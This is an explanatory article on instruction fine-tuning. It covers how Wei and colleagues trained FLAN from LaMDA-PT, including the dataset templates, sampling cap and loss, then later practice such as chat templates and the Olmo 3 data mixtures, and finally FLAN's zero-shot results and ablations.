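# Instruction fine-tuning: what it does to a language model's answers, helpfulness and biases

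## What is instruction fine-tuning, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Instruction fine-tuning is a stage in training a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on many tasks, each phrased as a plain-language request and paired with the answer they want. The resulting model responds to requests more reliably, often even on kinds of task that were not in the training set. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) named the method "instruction tuning" in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They tried it on a model with 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that store what a model has learned, and named the tuned model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net.

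### What a language model does before tuning

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a model's vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of others. To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model outputs an end marker or reaches a length limit.

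Pretraining builds this ability. Developers feed in existing text, most of it from the web, and at each position compare the model's prediction with the token that really comes next. They then adjust the parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the actual token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. A position where the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss; a position where it gave only 0.01 adds about 4.6. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers, and so the training can run over trillions of tokens. The product is a pretrained model, or base model.

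A base model returns a likely continuation of whatever text a user types in (the prompt), and a likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. Wei and colleagues give an example from LaMDA-PT, the base model from which they made FLAN. When asked to translate the sentence "The dog runs." into French, the model responded with "The dog runs after the cat" instead of a translation. The team found that the base model scored near zero on most tasks that called for written output when they gave it only instructions.

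Before instruction fine-tuning, LaMDA-PT could already translate into French much better than it did when simply asked. With no worked examples and a prompt format designed for another model, it scored 11.2 on English-to-French translation by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. With five solved translations placed before the new sentence, the same model scored 31.5.

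### Two ways around the problem

Before FLAN, people who wanted a language model to do a particular job mostly either wrote the job as text for the model to continue or retrained the model for that job alone.

A user can prompt a language model to do a task by presenting the task as unfinished text instead of a question. In the blog post *Introducing FLAN*, Bosma and Wei (2021) give the example of classifying film reviews. The user writes a sentence that quotes the review and stops just before the verdict, and the model fills in "positive" or "negative". In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only the task. In few-shot use, it also contains some solved examples, and the model continues the pattern. Neither changes the model's weights.

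GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, popularized few-shot prompting, which means including examples of a task in the prompt. Its developers typically used 10 to 100 examples. Examples raised its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 64.3% to 71.2%, according to *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers. The gains varied by task. Even with examples, GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Without them, it did much worse on reading comprehension, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Wei and colleagues suspected that prompts without examples often look too unlike the pretraining text. Writing a prompt that resembles that text takes trial and error, and examples take up space in the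 limited amount of text a model can process at once.

In ordinary fine-tuning, developers continue training a pretrained model on labelled examples of a single task, so that the model needs no description of the task. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) mentions two sociologists who fine-tuned several models to detect a social media post's stance towards a politician. The models improved with more hand-labelled posts. This approach works well where labels exist, but Bosma and Wei point out that each task requires many training examples and another full set of weights to store. Storing these sets soon becomes impractical for a model with over a hundred billion parameters. Narrow training also makes a model somewhat less flexible on other tasks.

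Instruction fine-tuning combines both approaches. It changes the weights, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and produces a single model that takes its task from the prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) formalise the difference in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. A model fine-tuned for one task learns a mapping M(x) = y from an input x, such as a film review, to an output y, such as "positive". A model fine-tuned on instructions learns M(Iₜ, x) = y, where Iₜ is the written instruction for task t. The test is whether the model still gives good outputs when the instruction describes a task outside the training set. If it does, a user can apply the model to a new task by writing a sentence that says what to do, without labelled data or retraining.

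### Three ways to ask the same question

An appendix to the FLAN paper shows how much the wording changes by presenting one natural language inference item in the styles of FLAN, GPT-3, and T5, an earlier Google model that reads and writes text for every task. Sentence A of the item is "At my age you will probably have learnt one lesson." Sentence B is "It's not certain how many lessons you'll learn by your thirties."

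| Style | Prompt | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | cb hypothesis: *A* premise: *B* | A dataset's tag followed by labelled fields |
| GPT-3 | *A* question: *B* true, false, or neither? answer: | A quiz sheet with the last answer left blank |
| FLAN | Premise: *A* Hypothesis: *B* Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | A question to a person |

(The appendix labels the two sentences one way round for T5 and the other way round for FLAN. The comparison of styles survives the slip.)

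The tag "cb" stands for CommitmentBank, the dataset the item came from. It works only for a model trained on data that carries the tag, so the T5 style doesn't help with a new task. The GPT-3 style needs no such training, but whoever writes the prompt has to work out what kind of document would naturally contain the question and end where the answer belongs. For one reading-comprehension dataset, GPT-3's developers tried a prompt that imitated a school test with an answer key. The FLAN style is a direct request, which Wei and colleagues hoped would let people without technical training use large models.

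Base models respond badly to the direct style, as in the dog example. The team therefore used the GPT-3 wording whenever they measured LaMDA-PT. If they had given both models the FLAN wording, the untuned one would have looked far worse than it was, which would have exaggerated the benefit of tuning.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers had described tasks to models in words before 2021. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) recast ten language tasks as questions about a passage. For translation, the model received an English text and a question asking for its German version. Because the question specified the task, a single network could handle all ten with no parts reserved for any of them. Training on all the tasks together had mixed results. The score rose from 15.6 to 34.7 on a test of extracting relations between people and things, where the tested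 relations never appeared in training, but English-to-German translation fell from 25.5 to 13.7. The researchers already expected that questions in natural language would help a model generalise to new tasks, but their network did not start from a pretrained language model, so it had much less to draw on.

*UnifiedQA* (2020) added the use of a pretrained model. It trained one text-to-text system on four question-answering formats, and that system performed on par with eight systems that each specialised in one dataset. The system also did well on datasets it had not been trained on if they used one of the four formats, though a new dataset in a familiar format is less novel than a new type of task.

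Mishra and colleagues moved to written instructions in April 2021 with Natural Instructions, a collection of 61 tasks. It uses the directions that researchers had originally given to crowdworkers, the people they pay online to build datasets. These directions define the task, list things to avoid, and include good and bad examples with reasons. The group fine-tuned BART, a small model compared with GPT-3, on some of the tasks and tested it on others. The instructions improved results on the unseen tasks by 19%. Adding more training tasks helped further, but only when the model received the instructions. Performance was still well below the group's estimate of what was possible, and people who followed the same instructions answered correctly more than 96% of the time.

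FLAN came out that September. Bosma and Wei acknowledged that others had trained on instructions before them and claimed only to be the first, to their knowledge, to do it at scale. FLAN had roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the BART model. Mishra and colleagues had used directions that predated the data, with definitions averaging about 65 tokens, while the FLAN team wrote short instructions, typically a single sentence, for datasets that already existed.

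A month later, another group released T0, a fine-tuned version of T5 with 11 billion parameters. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that T0 often outperformed models many times its size on tasks it had not trained on. It is hard to say which method was better because the two projects, as Wei and colleagues note, used different kinds of model, pretraining text and mixtures of tasks. Together, the results show that the effect did not depend on one laboratory's model.

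### Names that cause confusion

The FLAN paper appeared online in 2021 and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022, so it can be cited as either "Wei et al., 2021" or "Wei et al., 2022". Stoltz and colleagues use the earlier year, and Mishra and colleagues use the later one. "Wei et al., 2022" is also the usual citation for a well-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which shares three authors with FLAN, Jason Wei, Maarten Bosma and Quoc Le. Chain-of-thought prompting puts worked solutions in the prompt, including the intermediate steps, to get the model to write out its own steps. Unlike instruction fine-tuning, it does not change the model's weights.

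The label "instruction-tuned" causes more serious confusion. In the FLAN paper, it describes a model trained after pretraining only on instructions and correct answers. Many writers now apply it to any model that follows instructions, and most such models have also had preference training, in which the model learns from judgements about which of several answers is better. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the standard case, learned first from answers that hired labelers had written and then from the labelers' rankings of its own answers. Stoltz and colleagues give both FLAN and InstructGPT as examples of instruction-tuned models, even though they treat preference training as a separate kind of training a paragraph later.

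Suppose a study finds that "instruction-tuned" models are more polite than base models, or lean further to one side politically. If the models had both kinds of training, either could be the cause. To isolate the effect of instruction fine-tuning, researchers have to compare a base model with a copy that has had only that training, and they often can't do this with released models that have "instruct" in their names.

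### Its place in training today

Instruction fine-tuning now comes near the start of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It is usually part of a broader stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, including conversations. Preference training often follows. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model for European Portuguese that went through 14,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning and was then trained on 478,000 preference comparisons. For mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, developers commonly add reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's attempts and training strengthens the successful ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of reinforcement learning, notes that such projects often start from an instruct model and skip further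 preference training. The guide describes supervised fine-tuning as the step that gets answers into the right format, and stresses that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes. A model can be trained without the supervised step, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with one reasoning model, R1-Zero. The step also takes little computation compared with pretraining. Türkoğlu reports that OpenAI used 4.9 petaflop/s-days on supervised fine-tuning for its largest InstructGPT model, a little over 0.1% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

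## How did Wei et al. train FLAN?

Writing a large collection of new tasks and answers would have taken a lot of work, so Wei and colleagues converted published datasets instead. They took 62 datasets from TensorFlow Datasets, a public library of research data, and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task. Summarization was the largest cluster, with eleven datasets, and translation had eight. Other clusters covered natural language inference, reading comprehension, sentiment analysis, answering questions from memory, and describing structured data in sentences. A miscellaneous cluster included mathematics problems and judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical.

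The sorting was partly subjective. For example, asking whether two sentences are paraphrases amounts to asking whether each follows from the other, but the team kept paraphrase and inference separate because researchers treat them as separate tasks.

### From a dataset entry to a training example

A dataset entry has several fields but usually no instruction. For example, one entry in BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, consists of a paragraph on how to become a Canadian citizen, a question about Canadian grandfathers, and the answer "no". Wei et al. turned such entries into instructions by writing templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps for the fields. Filling one of the BoolQ templates with this entry gives the following training example.

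| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Input: passage | The paragraph on Canadian citizenship |
| Input: question | "Can we conclude that can i get canadian citizenship if my grandfather was canadian?" |
| Input: options | no, yes |
| Target | no |

The question is clumsily worded because a program pastes the fields into the gaps without adjusting the grammar. The options line lists the valid answers, and the target is what the model learns to produce.

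Wei et al. wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Sharing templates across a cluster would not have worked well, because even similar datasets need different wording. For example, one contains film reviews and another contains Yelp reviews. Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task. With an ordinary film review template, the model reads a review and gives the verdict, but with a reversed one it is given the verdict and has to write the review. This way, a dataset with one-word labels can also supply long target answers.

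During training, a program picked one of the ten templates at random for each example. The team hoped this variety would stop the model from overfitting, or adapting too closely, to one wording. A later experiment suggests it did little. Models trained with one, four or ten templates per dataset performed almost equally well on unfamiliar types of task, and the small difference disappeared once each cluster contributed several datasets. Wei and colleagues suggest that such large models may not easily overfit to a single task.

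### Drawing from datasets of very different sizes

Some datasets had over 100,000 examples, while CommitmentBank had only 200 for training. Wei et al. used at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset, but the largest were still 150 times the size of CommitmentBank. If they had pooled all the examples and sampled at random, the model would rarely have trained on the small datasets.

The solution came from the paper that introduced T5, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). The probability of drawing the next example from dataset m is

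rₘ = min(eₘ, K) / Σ min(eₙ, K),

where eₘ is the number of examples in dataset m, K is a cap, and the sum runs over all the datasets. Below the cap, a dataset's share grows with its size. Above the cap, extra examples add variety but no further share. Wei and colleagues set K to 3,000.

Suppose the mixture contained only CommitmentBank, RTE (another inference dataset) and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Their capped sizes are 200, 2,290 and 3,000 examples, which add up to 5,490.

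| Dataset | Training examples | Share without the cap | Share with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank | 200 | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| RTE | 2,290 | 7.0% | 41.7% |
| HellaSwag | 30,000 | 92.3% | 54.6% |

The cap also affects how often each example is drawn. In this mixture, each CommitmentBank or RTE example has a 1 in 5,490 chance on any draw, and each HellaSwag example has a 1 in 54,900 chance, so examples from the small datasets repeat ten times as often as those from HellaSwag.

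The T5 team tried to give a model enough of each task to learn it, but not so much that it memorised the examples. Drawing equally from every dataset gave an average of only 76.1 on GLUE, a collection of English-language tests, probably in part because the model overfitted to the small datasets. A cap of about 262,000 examples raised the average to 81.7, but a cap of about two million lowered it to 79.8. English-to-French translation, which had a huge dataset, kept improving as the cap rose, so no single cap suited every task. FLAN's cap was far below any that the T5 team tried.

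### What the training rewards

Instruction fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but normally counts only the tokens of the answer. Wei and colleagues do not print a formula. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the conventional one, which for a single example is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(rⱼ | P, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁).

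Here P is the prompt (the instruction and its input), r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of the target answer, and p is the probability the model gives each token. At every position, the model receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have generated different ones.

In the BoolQ example, the target is the single word "no", which can be treated as one token. Suppose the model at first gives it a probability of 0.02, because a base model might continue the passage with another question, a new paragraph or a longer sentence. The loss is −log 0.02, or 3.91. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to −log 0.9, or 0.105. Since the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1, this increase lowers the combined probability of the other tokens, including "yes" and the start of a new paragraph. A drop in the loss can therefore mean that the model has become better at answering the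 question, or only that it has become more likely to reply with one of the two permitted words.

The correction is larger when the model gives the correct token a lower probability, p. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, and the loss pushes the correct token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.98 at the start of this example and 0.1 at the end. Correct answers that the model already gives confidently therefore have little further effect on its weights.

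The conventional formula averages the loss over all answer tokens in a batch or dataset, so long answers count for more. A 200-token film review, for example, contributes 200 times as many terms to the average as a one-token verdict.

### The training run

Wei et al. started with LaMDA-PT, a language model that Google had pretrained on web pages, computer code, dialogue and Wikipedia. About 10% of the text was not in English. Google also trained this model further on dialogue to make a chatbot called LaMDA, but FLAN did not use that version.

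Wei and colleagues trained FLAN for 30,000 steps. Each step computed the loss on a batch of 8,192 tokens, then adjusted the weights slightly to lower it. The learning rate, which scales these adjustments, was 3 × 10⁻⁵. They calculated the adjustments from the loss with Adafactor, an optimizer that uses less memory than most, which matters for a model with 137 billion parameters.

Inputs could be up to 1,024 tokens long and targets up to 256. Many examples are much shorter, so the team used packing, which joins several examples into one sequence, to avoid wasting computation on padding. A special end marker separated each input from its target. The team trained on summarization but did not test it, because most of the summarization datasets have articles that average more than 1,024 tokens.

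A training run took about 60 hours on 128 cores of TPUv3, Google's AI chip. The team trained a separate model for each type of task it wanted to test, leaving that type out of the training mixture.

The amount of text was small by pretraining standards:

30,000 steps × 8,192 tokens = 245,760,000 tokens.

LaMDA-PT's pretraining covered 2.49 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as many as fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues compare the two stages by number of steps and put fine-tuning at under 2% of pretraining. Token counts better show how little new material the model received, because the number of steps doesn't account for how much text each step processed.

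If an average example took 200 tokens, the run covered roughly 1.2 million examples. The sizes of the 62 datasets, each capped at 3,000 examples, add up to at most 186,000. Each example in a small dataset would then have come up more than six times, while many in the largest datasets might never have come up.

### Chat templates

Later developers still raised the probability of a desired answer, but changed the layout of the examples. A FLAN example consists of an input and a target. Assistants now hold conversations, so developers lay out their training data as a series of turns. A chat template puts a special marker before each turn to show whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or the system, which are the usual roles. The system turn holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service.

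*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data and code along with its models. The models' template has a fourth role, the environment, for the results of web searches and other tool use. The system turn lists the available tools, and tags enclose the model's requests to use them. The team added new tokens to the vocabulary for these tags because early tests suggested that this worked better for the Instruct model than writing them as ordinary text.

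The markers solve the same problem as the unfinished sentences that people wrote for GPT-3. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the software puts it in a user turn, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and has the model continue. A model trained on many such conversations will most likely write an answer.

The markers have no such effect before training. In a separate experiment, Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model whose training data contained little special formatting. Simple prompts worked much better with this model than the formatted templates that post-trained models use. Similarly, LaMDA-PT did better with GPT-3's wording than with FLAN's.

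### Should the instruction count in the loss?

Scoring only the answer is a convention, and two groups have tested whether it is the best choice. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, trained models to predict the instruction as well as the answer, leaving out only the template markers.

It helped most when the instructions were long and the answers short, or when there were few examples. In one test, they trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 13,533 examples of this kind. Its win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8% on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. With LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, the win rate barely changed, going from 33.1% to 32.9%.

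Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. A model can soon memorise short answers because they contain few tokens, and predicting the instructions too gives it more to learn. The LIMA results partly support this. Including the instructions raised the model's loss on answers in the training data (from 1.37 to 1.45) but lowered it on answers from another collection (from 1.32 to 1.17). Yet the win rate on the same dataset did not improve, so less overfitting was not enough to make the judge prefer the model's answers. The group offers its method as guidance for particular cases, not as a general replacement.

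Chatterjee and colleagues multiplied the loss on prompt tokens by one weight and the loss on answer tokens by another, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2. They did 525 training runs across five models and three datasets. The conventional weights, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the answer, never had the best average over their five benchmarks. Weights of 1 for both were best in only one of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset. The best weights beat the conventional ones by an average of 6.55%.

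That average probably overstates the method's benefit. For each pairing, the researchers chose the best of 35 settings using the same benchmark scores they reported, so some of the gain is luck. More than half of the pairings gained under 3%, while one gained 20%. The best weights also varied from case to case, so a developer would have to search for them. Ignoring the prompt still worked best in over 40% of individual benchmark results.

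Recent practice still follows this convention. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model, lists prompts among the masked tokens, which don't count toward the loss.

### Where the answers come from now

The answers FLAN was trained on came from datasets that researchers had built for other purposes, so many were only a word or a phrase, and some may have been wrong. One sample in the FLAN appendix gives an English sentence about the town of Nordenham, but the German translation paired with it is about a slope near a different place. The mistake could be in the dataset or just in the appendix, but a model trained on such a pair would learn to give the wrong answer.

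Developers have since turned to answers written or chosen to train an assistant. InstructGPT's labelers wrote such answers themselves. LIMA's creators selected theirs mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange, Reddit and wikiHow, and wrote some themselves. An OpenAI model generated the examples for Alpaca, an early and widely copied dataset. A cleaned version of Alpaca has about 52,000 examples.

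Model-written data has become common because it is easier to produce in large amounts. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, includes synthetic tasks in mathematics, programming and following precise instructions. A model writes such tasks from the points of view of many invented people, which makes them more varied. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) built on that recipe and used 939,104 prompts. By the end of 2025, the Olmo 3 Instruct mixture had 2,152,112. The breakdown below groups its sources by subject.

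| Type of data | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and other reasoning tasks with checkable answers | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| Conversation and precise instructions | 446,371 | 20.7% |
| Programming | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Use of software tools | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| Safety, including harmful requests | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Multilingual data | 99,987 | 4.6% |
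| FLAN | 89,981 | 4.2% |
| Tables and fixed answers | 5,069 | 0.2% |

The largest source of conversation is WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots, with 302,406 prompts. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the answers written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with answers from the newer GPT-4.1. In most of the tool-use data, other models wrote the user's request, the tool's output and the assistant's replies.

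FLAN data now makes up about one prompt in 24. The team decided what to include by adding one type of data at a time to a base mixture of 100,000 examples and training the previous model, OLMo 2, on the result. Adding FLAN raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 29.5 to 35.0, and on school mathematics problems from 30.1 to 34.7. Converted datasets like FLAN therefore still seem useful for tasks with definite answers. Adding FLAN left the AlpacaEval score for conversation at 5.8, whereas adding WildChat raised it to 19.2.

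The modern mixture doesn't have many more examples than FLAN's. FLAN had 62 datasets with a limit of 30,000 examples each, so it could have used up to 1.86 million. The main difference is that the modern examples are longer. *Olmo Hybrid* used almost the same number of examples as Olmo 3 Instruct and reports 3.4 billion tokens, about fourteen times as many as the whole FLAN run. Its reasoning version, which learns to write out long solutions before answering, used 2.9 million examples and 47.6 billion tokens.

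A model trained on answers written by other models can also pick up their habits. The OLMo 2 team noticed that its model was making up a knowledge cutoff date and opening answers with "As an AI language model...". The team linked this behaviour to synthetic instructions that mentioned cutoff dates, and removed them from a later version of the mixture. Any bias in the source model's answers could spread in the same way, and would be harder to find than a stock phrase.

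The starting point for instruction tuning has also changed since FLAN. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in the last part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for later stages. They then trained the Instruct model from a version that had already learned to write out its reasoning, which raised its average score from 44.5 to 47.8 in a test on an intermediate model. A base model of this kind has already had some practice following instructions, so comparing it with the finished model would miss part of what instruction data does. LaMDA-PT's training had no such stage, so FLAN provides a cleaner before-and-after test than many newer models.

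## Did FLAN do tasks it had not been trained on?

Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on types of task they had kept out of its training. FLAN did better than LaMDA-PT, the base model it came from, on most of these when neither model was given solved examples. But the gains ranged from very large to none, and with a few examples in its prompt, LaMDA-PT came close to FLAN's score or beat it on many tasks.

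### Leaving out a whole type of task

FLAN is a set of models trained by the same method, each without the type of task it would be tested on. To test it on natural language inference, the team removed all seven inference datasets from the training mixture and trained a model on the rest. To test it on translation, they put the inference data back, removed the translation data, and trained another model.

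Some earlier researchers had counted a task as new if the model had not trained on that particular dataset, which is an easier test. SNLI and MNLI, for instance, are separate inference datasets, but both require the model to judge how two sentences relate, so a model trained on SNLI has already practised the task in MNLI. Wei and colleagues also removed neighbouring clusters that obviously overlapped, such as the paraphrase data when testing inference.

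The rule covers only fine-tuning, and LaMDA-PT's pretraining text came largely from the web. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the T0 paper, points out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which are in effect training data for question answering. A "new" type of task in these experiments is therefore one that was absent from the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining text may well have included examples of it.

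For each dataset, the team averaged FLAN's score over up to ten templates to estimate how well it would answer a request worded in an ordinary way. They tested LaMDA-PT with GPT-3's prompts, which suit a base model better.

### Large gains on some tasks and none on others

The scores below are for prompts without examples. Translation uses BLEU, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

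| Dataset | Task | LaMDA-PT | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science questions | 41.8 | 77.4 |
| WMT '14 | English-to-French translation | 11.2 | 32.9 |
| Natural Questions | Answering people's search queries from memory | 3.2 | 18.6 |
| StoryCloze | Choosing the right ending for a short story | 79.5 | 92.2 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation | 57.0 | 56.4 |
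| WSC273 | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.0 | 80.8 |

FLAN scored almost six times as high as LaMDA-PT on Natural Questions, but still got more than four out of five questions wrong. On multiple-choice tasks such as OpenBookQA, FLAN's prompt listed the possible answers, so some of the gain there may come from the format.

Wei and colleagues explain the failures by the kind of task. HellaSwag and WSC273 can be written as unfinished text, which a base model is already trained to continue, so an instruction adds little. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of the seven datasets for commonsense reasoning and for working out what words refer to. BoolQ is different, because LaMDA-PT was already good at it.

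This explanation is only partly convincing, since StoryCloze also requires a continuation and its score rose by almost 13 points. ReCoRD, where the model fills a gap in a statement about a news article, fits the explanation better. Given one solved example each, the untuned model scored 87.6 and FLAN only 77.0, so tuning seems to have lowered the score. The T0 team found more direct support for the explanation. T0 scored a median of 33.65% on HellaSwag with instructions in the prompt and 57.93% without them. On Winogrande, another test of what pronouns refer to, removing the instructions made no substantial difference.

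### How the untuned model does with examples

With five solved examples in its prompt, LaMDA-PT scored 31.5 on English-to-French translation, almost as high as FLAN's score with none. Without examples, the untuned model had no clear sign that it should translate. Most of the zero-shot gain in English-to-French therefore comes from FLAN's ability to identify the requested task from a sentence, and very little comes from better French.

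The same comparison comes out differently for other tasks.

| Task | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-French translation | 11.2 | 31.5 (five) | 32.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 18.4 | 55.1 (ten) | 55.0 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 51.0 | 92.3 (five) | 92.6 |
| WebNLG, describing data in sentences | 13.9 | 68.3 (three) | 50.6 |
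| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | 76.9 | 83.3 (one) | 94.1 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 83.7 (ten) | 92.2 |
| ANLI R1, difficult inference questions | 39.6 | 39.0 (five) | 47.7 |

(The WebNLG figures measure how many words the output shares with a reference text.)

On TriviaQA and SST-2, a handful of examples helped LaMDA-PT as much as fine-tuning on dozens of other datasets. On WebNLG, they helped far more. The last three rows are better evidence that fine-tuning gave FLAN something that examples could not. On ANLI R1, where guessing would score 33.3, examples did not help the untuned model, while fine-tuning raised the score by 8 points.

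### "20 of 25 datasets"

In the paper's best-known result, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples. FLAN also beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets when only GPT-3 was given examples.

The count of 20 uses FLAN's best template for each dataset. The team chose it by trying all the templates on development data, which are labelled examples set aside for such choices. Someone with a new task and no labelled data could not do this, and the choice can matter a lot. On CommitmentBank, whose test has only 56 questions, FLAN averaged 64.1 across templates but scored 83.9 with the best one. On WNLI, another inference dataset, it averaged 61.0 and scored 74.6 with the best template.

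GPT-3's published scores probably had a similar advantage. The T0 team tested GPT-3 on RTE, which has two possible answers, using ten different prompts. The prompt from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53%, barely above chance. OpenAI had reported 63.5%. The comparison with FLAN may therefore be fairer than it looks, but it shows both models at close to their best, and ordinarily worded prompts could give a different count.

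The total also depends on how the models were tested. Wei and colleagues first tested FLAN on a different set of TriviaQA questions from the one OpenAI had used. When they switched to OpenAI's set, FLAN scored higher than GPT-3, which brought the total to 20. GPT-3 and FLAN also differ in size and pretraining text, so comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT is a better way to measure the effect of fine-tuning.

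### Which parts of the training mattered

The team ran a series of ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes.

In one experiment, the FLAN researchers kept three clusters of tasks for testing (commonsense reasoning, inference, and answering questions from memory) and trained on between one and seven of the others. The average score on the test clusters rose with each added training cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. They added the clusters in a single order, starting with those that had the most datasets, so the experiment cannot show which ones helped most.

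Training on four datasets per cluster instead of one also helped, raising the average by almost 10%, whereas extra prompt templates hardly helped. But when the T0 team went from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7, the median score rose on 8 of 11 datasets. They suggest that their prompts were more varied than FLAN's. One prompt, for a dataset of duplicate questions, has the user pose as a Quora administrator asking whether to merge two posts.

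In another ablation, Wei and colleagues tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks would have been enough. They trained one model on inputs and outputs without instructions, so that it received "The dog runs." and had to produce the French translation. They trained another with a tag naming the task and dataset before each input.

| Training prompt | Test prompt | Inference | Reading | Questions from memory | Translation | Average |
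|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset tag | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset tag | Dataset tag | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

The same average for LaMDA-PT with GPT-3's prompts is about 38.5, calculated from the individual scores in the paper. Training on the tasks without any description of them therefore left the model no better at new ones than before. Training with tags raised the average by 8 or 9 points, and training with instructions raised it by almost 17.

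Some of FLAN's lead in this table must come from familiarity with instructions, because two of the three other set-ups used them only at test time. The set-up in the last row used tags in both training and testing, but a tag for an unfamiliar dataset gives the model little information about the task, while an instruction describes it in words the model already knows. Tags came out ahead only on inference, probably by chance. That lead comes largely from a score of 83.9 on CommitmentBank, which has only 56 questions, and FLAN reached the same score with its best template.

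The team also made a version of FLAN that was given up to 16 solved examples in its prompts, in both training and testing. This raised the average score in every cluster, most of all for tasks with long or complicated answers. The WebNLG score rose from 50.6 to 68.5. The wording of the instruction also mattered less. On CommitmentBank, the standard deviation between templates fell from 14.7 points to 4.4. But on tasks where examples had already helped LaMDA-PT a great deal, FLAN had little or no advantage when both models were given examples. FLAN scored 68.5 on WebNLG against LaMDA-PT's 68.3, and 20.5 on English-to-Romanian translation against LaMDA-PT's 22.9.

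The final ablation replaced human-written instructions with prompt tuning, which uses labelled examples to learn a short series of numerical vectors that go in front of the input, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Wei and colleagues learned a separate set of vectors for each of eight language-understanding tasks, again using a FLAN model that had not been trained on that task's cluster. With 32 labelled examples, LaMDA-PT averaged 63.8 and FLAN 78.1. With the full datasets, the averages were 79.2 and 87.4. An untuned model with thousands of labelled examples and a prompt optimized for it should be able to identify the task, so the remaining 8-point gap is hard to attribute to FLAN understanding the request better. The gap suggests that instruction fine-tuning also left the model's weights in a more useful state for this sort of task.

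### Had the model already read the tests?

LaMDA-PT's pretraining text could have contained the test questions themselves. To check, the team removed every test example that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the pretraining text and scored FLAN again on the rest. For English-to-French translation, about three quarters of the examples remained, and the score moved from 31.3 to 31.5. For OpenBookQA it moved from 74.6 to 74.8. (These runs used one template, so they differ from the averages above.)

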